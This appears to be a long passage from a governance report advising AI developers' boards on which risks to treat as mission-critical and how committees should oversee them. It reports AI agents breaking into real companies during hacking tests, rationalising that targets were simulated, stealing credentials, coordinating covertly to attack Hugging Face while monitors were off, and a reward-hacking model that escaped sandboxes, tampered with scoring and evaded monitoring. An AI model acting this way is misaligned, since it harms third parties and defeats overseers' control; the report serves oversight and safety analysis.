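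Directors should also check when staff wrote down the reason for leaving a risk off the list. If they did so before a complaint, a lawsuit or a journalist's question, the company probably left it off deliberately, but if they did so afterwards, they had probably overlooked it. A late entry is still useful if the board dates it honestly and asks the risk's new owner what happened in the meantime.

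## Choosing between misuse, loss of control and reputational harm

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 contains the longest public list of what could ruin an AI developer. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, roughly 30% of the document. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", criminal misuse, the Pentagon dispute and, as Nolan notes, the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

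Directors can't learn from the prospectus which of these risks matters most. It routinely says that an event "could adversely affect" the business. Ortutay quotes the phrase from a warning that the models may improve too fast for the company to make them safe, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it as the description of the whole section. The company also warns about local opposition to data centres, and the wording doesn't show which of these two risks worries it more. The length of the list doesn't show the company's priorities either, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

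Other developers' filings do not provide a ranking of risks. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, puts its share sale in 2027. SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic, listed in June 2026 with a prospectus of more than 250 pages, 38 of them on risk factors. That list is shorter and easier to read, but it is not ranked. US securities rules require companies to group risk factors under headings, but not to say which are worst.

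Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised" and refers to concerns both inside and outside the company, so investors learn that some people are worried but not how worried the management is. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

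Chakravorti instead objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible risk to Anthropic. His register of AI harms, compiled with Oxfam, has 103 entries and records who suffered each harm. He thinks the prospectus misses harms such as those to innocent people flagged by a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on software, and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic content. The prospectus mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm to everyone else.

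A prospectus is legally meant to inform investors, so criticizing it for being written for them is a little unfair. The criticism is more useful as a warning to directors, because a board that takes its list of risks from the prospectus will also adopt the investors' point of view. Chakravorti's register has the opposite bias. It does rank risks by severity, but it is based on harms people have already suffered, so a kind of catastrophe that has never happened before will never be at the top.

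Directors therefore have to make the choice themselves, and each of the three usual candidates has a serious case behind it.

### Misuse

Of the three risks, misuse has the clearest record of hurting people. Anthropic told investors that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks to find vulnerabilities, write malware and avoid detection. According to ABC News, the company also said that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have bypassed its safeguards before.

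A developer can also do a good deal about misuse, because it decides who may use its newest models and which requests to block. Its failures are often plain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, although most of the press led with the company's assessment of misalignment. The lapse shows that a control was missing, not that anybody planned an attack. But it is a good example of what directors could oversee, since they can notice that a filter is off without predicting what a terrorist will do.

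Putting misuse first is a problem because much of it depends on people and companies the board has no power over. An attacker still needs a badly defended target or, for a biological weapon, a laboratory. If one developer refuses to help, the attacker can try a rival's model, or download one and run it where no developer can close the account. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a mild example, in which researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI could not have stopped them by screening its own users more carefully.

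The best reply is that when a developer has the most capable model in the world, there may be some months in which no other model can do the same damage. Attackers gain most in those months because defenders have not yet adapted, and refusing then gives defenders time to repair the software that the model could break. The argument is strong for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but much weaker for a company whose models are half a year behind, because people it refuses could go elsewhere.

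A board that chooses misuse as a mission-critical risk has to include theft of the model, since a thief gets the model without its filters. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

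### Loss of control

The argument for prioritizing loss of control starts with how far the problem can spread. A person's misuse of a chatbot is confined to that chatbot, but a model that ignores its limits may do so in every product and in the research that produces the next model. The best-documented recent evidence is in Anthropic's prospectus, which describes four models that broke into real systems during tests. The company's other publications explain how this happened.

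Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched through 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In six of the runs, a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation. The models were doing a standard exercise in which they had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside firm's test environment had been set up wrongly.

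Each model responded differently when the evidence suggested that its target was real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of this test it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. It had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords the model stole and used.
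- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

SecurityWeek reports that the fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January. Anthropic found this break-in only in August because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts.

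A sceptical director could argue that someone had mistakenly left access open and the models had used it while following their instructions. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed operational security but added two faults in the models. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to support beliefs that suit its task, and recklessness, a willingness to do real damage to finish a narrow exercise. The later view is more convincing. Closing the network would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not have changed a model that continues after noticing that its victim is real, and many customers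 deliberately give agents internet access. The UK AI Security Institute had also deliberately allowed internet access in its own test, reported on August 4, and Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Showing that reckless agents could cause an irreversible disaster requires a further argument, and experts disagree about it.

### Christiano and his critics

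When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee on September 9, 2026, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano's reasoning begins with automated AI research. OpenAI has predicted that its models may be able to do all of its AI research within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once models can do this, each improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which can then improve training again. Shortages of chips and good ideas might slow this down. If they don't, he expects six months of this process to bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly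 ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared.

He adds that developers train agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. He considers the recent incidents evidence that this is more than a theory. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

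Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years. He said the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. In November he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", citing the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. The change may be smaller than the headlines suggested, since 4% is also proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view of what to do about the risk.

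Anthropic's published assessment sounds much less alarming than Christiano's. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's security incidents. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing its own models up to mid-July, while Christiano was forecasting what the whole industry might build. Directors who read only that the risk from current models is "low" could easily miss that a forecast for the next ones might be far worse.

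Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more basic disagreement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. For example, a model might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years. The idea builds on an earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

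Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they also need serious reform. On their view, a board that devoted all its effort to controlling the company's own models would neglect much of what determines whether a failure becomes a disaster.

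Kapoor and colleagues interpret much the same evidence differently from Christiano. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where anyone can check the answer, such as a mathematical proof, and open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If ability at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to research, hundreds of new theorems are weak evidence of how soon AI will automate it. But a lot of AI research is checkable. An engineer who changes a training method can measure whether the new model scores better. It is harder to check whether somebody chose the right question or noticed that the scores were misleading. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a laboratory's work is checkable, which a developer can investigate using its own records. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer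 models, so their findings could change quickly.

A board could accept nearly everything they say and still name loss of control as mission-critical. Slow-moving institutions make it less likely that an escaped model takes over the world, but those institutions did nothing to stop Opus 4.7 from taking data from a company that happened to have the wrong name. Their argument matters more for misuse, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one developer's refusals will protect people less than better-defended software and hospitals would.

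### Reputational harm

Loss of trust is probably the first of these harms that directors will face. All the products carry the company's name, so an embarrassment in one can put off customers of another. In its report on Anthropic's prospectus, ABC News included an unrelated story in which Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. The incident posed no risk of a model escaping control or of an epidemic, but people can easily understand and remember it.

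It is less clear whether such damage is large. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins and the missing filters, and lost in the appeals court over the Pentagon's designation. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz. He thought this growth was disappointing by the company's standards, but blamed unpopular models, a strong competitor and a problem with how long one model's data had to be kept. Customers seem to have cared more about which model worked best than about the bad news. But this is only one quarter, and companies with long contracts may leave later. Revenue might also have grown faster without the bad publicity.

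A worse problem with putting reputation first is that it gives managers a reason to hide things. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had noticed. A company concerned mainly with its reputation could have fixed the problem and kept quiet. Anthropic also lists candour as a risk in the prospectus, warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

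The usual argument for honesty is that a cover-up does more damage than the original failure if people discover it. But a manager who thinks an incident will stay hidden can use the same reasoning to justify concealing it. The argument for honesty therefore has to rest on something besides reputation, or it will fail in the cases where it matters most.

Reputation also gives engineers very little to work on. They can repair a filter or a test environment, but if they are told to protect the company's name, they have to guess which failure the board has in mind. The Pentagon dispute is the main exception, because the damage came from a decision rather than a fault. Directors had to decide which uses of the models to refuse and accept the consequences, since monitoring could not have reduced that risk.

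A board that still wants to name reputational harm as a mission-critical risk should define it in terms of the company's honesty, for example by asking whether its public claims about safety match its internal records, as Arlen suggested for cybersecurity. Press coverage and customer surveys are poor measures because both are most favorable when nobody knows what went wrong.

### Naming the shared cause

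Misuse, loss of control and reputational harm are all outcomes or types of harm. A board can instead name what would cause them, a shared model or set of safeguards that the company can't rely on.

The Blue Bell case supports this approach. The mission-critical risk there was contaminated ice cream, which led to the deaths, the recall and the loss of customers. Directors who had named "loss of consumer trust" as the risk would have been monitoring a consequence instead of its cause. The Stanford argument about shared systems supports a similar conclusion on legal grounds, though no court has adopted it.

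Anthropic's prospectus warns that any systemic flaw in today's models "could propagate into the next versions of models and products". The flaw could then grow with each generation and become hard to find. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (P.M. Carpenter, 2026) quotes this passage with some mockery. The passage attracted less attention than the warnings about extinction, but it is more useful to a director because it identifies something staff can inspect.

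Anthropic has also tested how far the effects of flawed training can spread. Its models learn partly by attempting tasks in artificial environments that score the results, and defects in some environments let a model earn a high score by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, then tested it in simulated emergencies. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring, evade safety monitoring, and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy its grader.

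A board that received separate reports on misuse and loss of control would see the weapons advice in one and the escapes in the other, and might never learn that both came from the same training. In the cybersecurity simulations, the model behaved worse than it did before it learned to cheat in the defective environments, and worse than several models Anthropic has released. This comparison makes it likely that the defective environments caused the worse behavior in the simulations, but it doesn't show that they caused the real break-ins. Anthropic claims only that they probably contributed to those.

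The company had been struggling with such defects for months. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Automated monitors had flagged some of these, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the warnings. A director could understand figures like these without knowing how to train a model, just as a Blue Bell director could have understood positive tests for listeria.

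The obvious danger is defining the risk too vaguely. "Our model might be unreliable" covers everything from a wrong date to a global catastrophe, so it helps directors no more than the prospectus does. Models have no equivalent of the yes-or-no laboratory test for contaminated food. The board would have to write something narrower, such as "The shared model may not stay within the limits we set, and our safeguards may fail to stop it or the people who misuse it."

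Even this version leaves out some risks. A shortage of computing power is unrelated to the shared cause. If the company's own leaders used a perfectly obedient model to seize power, the model's reliability would be part of the problem. The immediate cause of the summer's break-ins was an outside firm's test environment, so the model is not the only shared part. A board that took "shared cause" to mean the model alone would have missed the test environment.

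### Naming several risks and refusing to rank them

Many legislators and developers avoid choosing between risks. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal lists four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and does not rank them. The European code also lists four without ranking them.

A developer has practical reasons to leave these risks unranked. Biologists and security engineers know different things, and it would be odd to tell the biologists that their work comes second because of a guessed probability. An unranked list also limits the harm from a bad forecast. If the board ranks one risk first and turns out to be wrong, the others may have gone without staff for a year.

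A developer has to rank the risks on its list once two of them need the same people. Anthropic faced this in April, when it made security a company-wide goal that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took researchers off training, and paused most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. Putting security first was reasonable, but the company later admitted that it had overlooked its evaluations in this effort, above all those run by outside firms, where the break-ins had happened.

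Work on one risk can also make another worse. The models that carried out the break-ins were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure the models' hacking ability. A measure against misuse had therefore created an opportunity for loss of control. If the two risks have separate owners, each owner can do a sensible job while neither is responsible for how work on one risk affects the other.

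A board that refuses to rank its risks needs a rule for conflicts between them. It could assign staff first to the risk whose harm would be hardest to reverse. Or it could bar anyone from running a test for one risk until the person responsible for the other has approved the test conditions. Without such a rule, managers will end up ranking the risks through their staffing decisions.

### Which answer fits which meaning of "mission-critical"

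The right choice depends on which of the four senses of the term the directors have in mind.

| If mission-critical means a risk that... | Best answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| a court would expect the board to oversee | Misuse and loss of control, unranked | A statute that adds a risk or gives one priority |
| could put the company out of business | The shared cause | Proof that the company could quickly replace a faulty model in every product |
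| would defeat the company's stated purpose | Loss of control | Strong evidence that a permanent loss is very unlikely |
| would be a catastrophe for other people | Misuse or loss of control | A better estimate of how likely each is |

A court has little reason to rank the risks, because the statutes list misuse and loss of control together. If the company's survival is the test, the shared cause comes first because it can stop every source of revenue at once. A company committed to humanity's long-term benefit should worry most about harm that humanity could never correct, which suggests putting loss of control first. Reputational harm comes first only if directors want to know which large loss is most likely in an ordinary year. That is a sensible question for a finance committee, but it isn't one of the four questions considered here.

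The shared cause is the best single choice for most frontier developers. It fits the survival test directly and, if the board words it narrowly, also covers the main routes to catastrophe. The board can then list misuse and loss of control beneath it as two ways the shared system could fail. A company that builds on other firms' models, or mainly sells companion chatbots, may have good reason to choose differently.

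The answer in the last row of the table depends on probabilities that experts dispute. In the invented example earlier, the cyberattack and the biological attack together gave misuse an expected public cost of $4.5 billion a year. Loss of control would have cost $1,000 billion if it happened, so it outranks misuse when its yearly probability is above 0.45%. The example assumed 0.2%, which puts misuse first. Christiano's September figure was 4% for the whole industry, and if five developers shared that equally, each would account for 0.8%, which puts loss of control first. Nobody has the evidence to choose between the 0.2% and 0.8% figures.

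The dispute matters less for the company's survival, because loss of control remains the most likely cause of ruin in that example at any yearly probability above 0.1%. Directors need to decide whether they are confident that the probability is below 0.1%, rather than whether Christiano's 4% or his 10% is more accurate. A company that found a break-in seven months late would struggle to justify that confidence.

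Directors can estimate the size of a loss even while its probability is disputed. Daniel Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A developer could do this privately. Staff would describe one event in detail, such as an agent corrupting the records of 40 hospitals, and estimate who would be hurt, what it would cost and how much of that the company could pay.

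The disputed probabilities matter most when a precaution requires a large sacrifice. Sealing test environments and monitoring them in real time is worth doing whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 10%, so both Christiano and his critics could support it. Christiano also wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly a year. A company that did this alone might fall behind the leading developers. Directors who accept his figure have a strong case for seeking such a pause, preferably together with their rivals, while those who think the risk is a hundred times smaller would probably be right to refuse.

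## Giving the named risk to the board, and revising the choice

Directors who name a mission-critical risk become responsible for making sure they hear about it, whether or not managers want to tell them. They need a committee responsible for the risk, regular reports they don't have to request, a rule for when they must be told immediately, a named officer, and minutes that show what they discussed.

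The committee's written charter should mention the risk and require the committee to report to the full board on fixed dates. The full board of SolarWinds went 26 months without such a report on cybersecurity. The officer should be one person, because members of a group can each assume somebody else has passed on the bad news. Since the McDonald's decision, officers have had their own legal duty to send warnings upwards, so this officer needs a way to reach the committee without going through the chief executive.

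A quarterly report suits slow changes, but an agent can break into another company's systems within an hour. The trigger should therefore be worded so that an engineer on a night shift can apply it quickly. "An agent has reached a system outside its test environment" is easier to judge than "a material safety event", which people can argue about for hours.

The minutes should record what directors asked, what managers answered and what changed as a result. A note that the board "discussed AI safety" would be little help to directors facing a suit like the one against Boeing's board.

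### A one-page report

Suppose a developer has named the shared cause as its risk: a model may not stay within its limits, and safeguards may fail. Its quarterly report to the committee might look like this, with invented figures.

| | This quarter | Last quarter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents ran | 5 million | 2 million | None |
| Share of tasks monitored | 60% | 95% | At least 90% |
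| Monitored tasks in which an agent left its permitted systems | 45 | 38 | Immediate notice if it reached an outsider |
| Successful attempts to get past the misuse filters | 6 | 5 | Immediate notice if the request concerned weapons |
| Safety fixes more than 30 days late | 4 | 1 | None |
| Planned tests that staff skipped or changed | 1 | 0 | Written reason for each |
| What staff don't know | Whether the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test | The same | Plan to find out by March |
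| Disagreement among managers | Head of security wants fewer agents until monitoring catches up; head of research does not | None | |
| Decision for the committee | Whether to limit agents to 3.3 million tasks next quarter | None | |

A manager could present the third row as good news even though total violations may have risen. The company monitored 3 million tasks this quarter and found 45 violations, or 15 per million, down from 20 per million last quarter. If agents behave the same way in unmonitored tasks, they committed about 75 violations in all, up from 40, and the number in unmonitored tasks rose from two to 30. Directors can work this out only because the page also gives the number of tasks and the share monitored.

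The proposed limit comes from the same figures. If the company can monitor 3 million tasks a quarter, 3.3 million is roughly the most it can run while monitoring 90% of them. The page also shows a disagreement between two managers, who might otherwise settle it before the meeting without telling the directors.

### Who decides at the leading developers

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. But managers normally decide what to release. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They then send their decision, the report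 and colleagues' criticisms of the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI describes this as a special case. Requiring a vote here is sensible, because any company in a race will find the argument tempting. But if managers conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the argument, and the directors don't get a required vote on that conclusion.

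Directors have other ways to learn that managers are wrong. They receive quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken its policy, and prompt notice if a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. At least 200 employees see the full risk report and can object to it. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and the reviewers have needed its approval. But a review that starts after a release may come too late. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, said he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

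OpenAI gives more power to people outside management. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, but the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can overrule it. According to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

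The October 2025 agreement with California supports that power. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the rule that directors consider only the mission also covers matters involving the committee's decisions, so directors could not properly resist a halt on the grounds that it would cost investors money. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes a legal scholar, Bartlett, who expected the committee to play a "pretty active role".

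But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". For this reason, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who attends the operating company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

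Google and Meta have a different problem, because their parent boards must oversee AI alongside many other risks, including competition law, privacy, advertising and social media. Stelling and colleagues gave the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks zero for a board risk committee. Their directors may still oversee AI, but an outsider could not tell from the frameworks which directors were responsible for it. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement required Meta to set up an independent board committee for privacy. Meta could use that committee as a model for one on AI, without waiting for a regulator to require it.

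One advantage of a conglomerate is that its advertising revenue could support it through a long delay to a model, but its directors may be less free to order such a delay. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so directors who stopped a release against his wishes could lose their seats.

### Could a pause survive a bad quarter?

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes three tests of whether a board's authority is real: who can order a pause, whether the company can afford one, and what happens to managers who ignore the order.

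He wants the rules to state what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override the pause. He also wants anyone who overrides it to give written reasons before the release. Anthropic's rules leave some of this open, including what happens if the board and the Trust disagree with management.

The Trust's power also depends on whether it fills its seats and on who can overrule it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a description by a pseudonymous writer, reports that in October, before the company listed its shares, the Trust could choose four of the seven directors but had left one seat vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

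Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model a 90-day delay to test whether the company can afford a pause. The model should show which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe customers, and how the delay would affect cash, financial forecasts and executives' pay. Sharma uses 90 days as a stress test and does not propose it as a standard length for a pause.

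Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion from July to September and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz, so its costs on that measure were about $15 billion. As a rough example, suppose a delay reduced a quarter's revenue by a fifth, or $3.4 billion, without reducing costs. A profit of about $1.8 billion would become a loss of about $1.5 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive many such losses, even allowing for the costs that adjusted margins usually leave out.

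Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are harder to manage. By Mowshowitz's figures, they are about six times its cash on hand. Anthropic needs either continued growth or more money from investors to meet them, so its directors should also ask what would happen after a second or third delay. They could at least make sure that nobody loses a bonus because the safety committee postponed a launch.

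Sharma's last test is whether the company promptly tells the responsible committee about any unauthorised override, corrects it and penalises whoever was responsible. Anthropic promises in its policy to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when a report of noncompliance proves true, but does not specify what would happen to a chief executive who released a model without the required approval. Outside stockholders could seldom enforce the Trust's rules themselves, because they would need to hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year before suing and keep that share until the case ended.

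None of the three tests covers the staff, who may have the final say. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to a disagreement about safety. Still, directors who plan to order a pause should explain to employees beforehand what might make one necessary, since many employees own shares that could lose value in a pause.

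### OpenAI's committee and the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack was the first serious public test of OpenAI's new arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates critical of the company's restructuring, examined how the arrangement had performed. The campaign had been more hopeful a year earlier, when it said in its *November Update* that the final terms were a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, partly because the foundation could halt a release.

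The September 2026 update describes several missed chances to raise the alarm. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents in separate test environments were leaving messages for one another, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and within days agents broke into Hugging Face.

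About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some also gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. If nobody had, the committee's power to halt a release was no help, because its members did not know about the danger and nobody was releasing a model. If the committee did know, it either let the evaluations continue or asked for changes that did not work. If the rules had required staff to tell the committee within a day of agents appearing to get around their isolation, the directors should have heard by June 27, at least ten days before the attack. They might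 have accepted the advice to carry on, but somebody would have had to defend that advice to them.

The campaign also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. OpenAI may still be providing help that outsiders can't see, because the operating company must supply the foundation with staff and resources under a contract that is not public. But the foundation has announced people it hired to give away money, so one might expect it to mention people who oversee safety.

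Kolter testified in May, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had held up other models, and he reported no resistance from management. After the attack, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation and published a technical account. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation.

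OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the incident and early results from its Astra model had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening controls on its test environments and agents' network access. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, ten days after announcing these changes, and had still not published the new version of its framework. The safeguards may have been ready, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not published its conditions for restarting.

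The committee seems to have real influence when managers bring it a model for release. There is much less evidence that it hears about trouble during training and testing, when a model can already harm other people. OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it isn't clear whether the committee could stop a training run as well as a release.

### A compulsory committee

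Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, rather than leave the decision to the companies. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not protected them from conflicts of interest or disputes among directors.

The safety committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety, from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. It would be modelled on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them. The safety committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require periodic audits and hold managers accountable for following the framework. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the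 expense.

Cost is a serious objection for a company with 20 employees but a minor one for a company with billions in revenue, so a law could exempt small developers, as California's law exempts them from its heaviest duties. Independence is harder to secure. Fan and Nguyen describe venture capital as tight-knit, and AI safety is too, so a suitable director may have trained many of the people whose work the committee reviews. Three experts on catastrophic risk might also overlook other risks, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

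The proposal also gives its committee less power than OpenAI's already has. The proposed committee could recommend a framework, but Fan and Nguyen do not say that it could halt a release, so the rest of the board could outvote it. A rule for startups would also leave out Google and Meta, whose frameworks are among the least clear about the board's role.

A legal requirement would still be useful as a minimum, because it would show outsiders which directors to hold responsible and prevent a founder from abolishing the committee after an argument. The Hugging Face attack happened at a company that already had a committee, so legislators who adopt the idea should also give the committee its own staff, the right to read internal safety records and the power to stop work.

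### When to reopen the choice

A board should review its named risks every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI promised to review its framework at least that often, but Not For Private Gain found that the version in force 17 months later still did not mention the separate foundation and operating company. Some events should also trigger an immediate review.

A new capability is the easiest to recognise, because developers test for it and know which threshold to compare the results with. OpenAI told the public about Astra's hacking ability the day after reaching its conclusion. Its staff had taken far longer to recognise what the agents' messages meant in the spring. An engineer who finds something strange in a log may have no rule to apply.

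A new use can change the risk even if the model stays the same. A developer might open its chatbot to children, or sell an agent that manages hospital records. Salespeople are the most likely to know about this in advance, so somebody responsible for safety should see large contracts before the company signs them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does this, but checks only whether a contract fits the existing policy, so a contract can pass the review and still create a risk that the policy does not mention.

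A developer should reconsider which risks are mission-critical after any serious incident, even one at another company. A rule covering only Anthropic's own incidents would not have prompted the search that uncovered its models' break-ins.

Heavier internal use is the hardest change to notice because it grows gradually and has no launch date. Anthropic addresses part of this problem in its risk reports, which cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that such a model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A board could also use a simpler measure, such as the share of changes to training software that no person has read, and reopen the choice when that share passes 20%.

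These events may move a risk that the company has only been watching onto the board's list. Once a risk meets its recorded condition for reconsideration, it should join the list automatically unless the committee votes to keep it off and records why. Otherwise, a busy committee can keep the risk off the list by never discussing it. The board should also decide which work will lose staff or money to the new priority, because listing a risk without giving it more resources doesn't change how the company handles it. The company doesn't have to wait until a risk is listed to apply safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, applies some before a model reaches its formal thresholds.

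A developer that removes a risk or relaxes a promise needs to publish its reason, because people outside the company may have relied on the earlier version. In a discussion of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that employees had called the old policy "an explicit commitment" and had told the commenter to hold the company to it. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, so critics could dispute them in detail. The company also reports small failures in its public log, such as finishing a set of tests three days late in 2024.

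When a company publishes its reason for weakening a rule, readers can ask whether that reason would have been just as good before the company found the rule inconvenient, though publishing it doesn't stop the company from weakening the rule. Anthropic applies a similar test to its safety goals, saying it will try to avoid lowering one "simply because we are unable to achieve" it.

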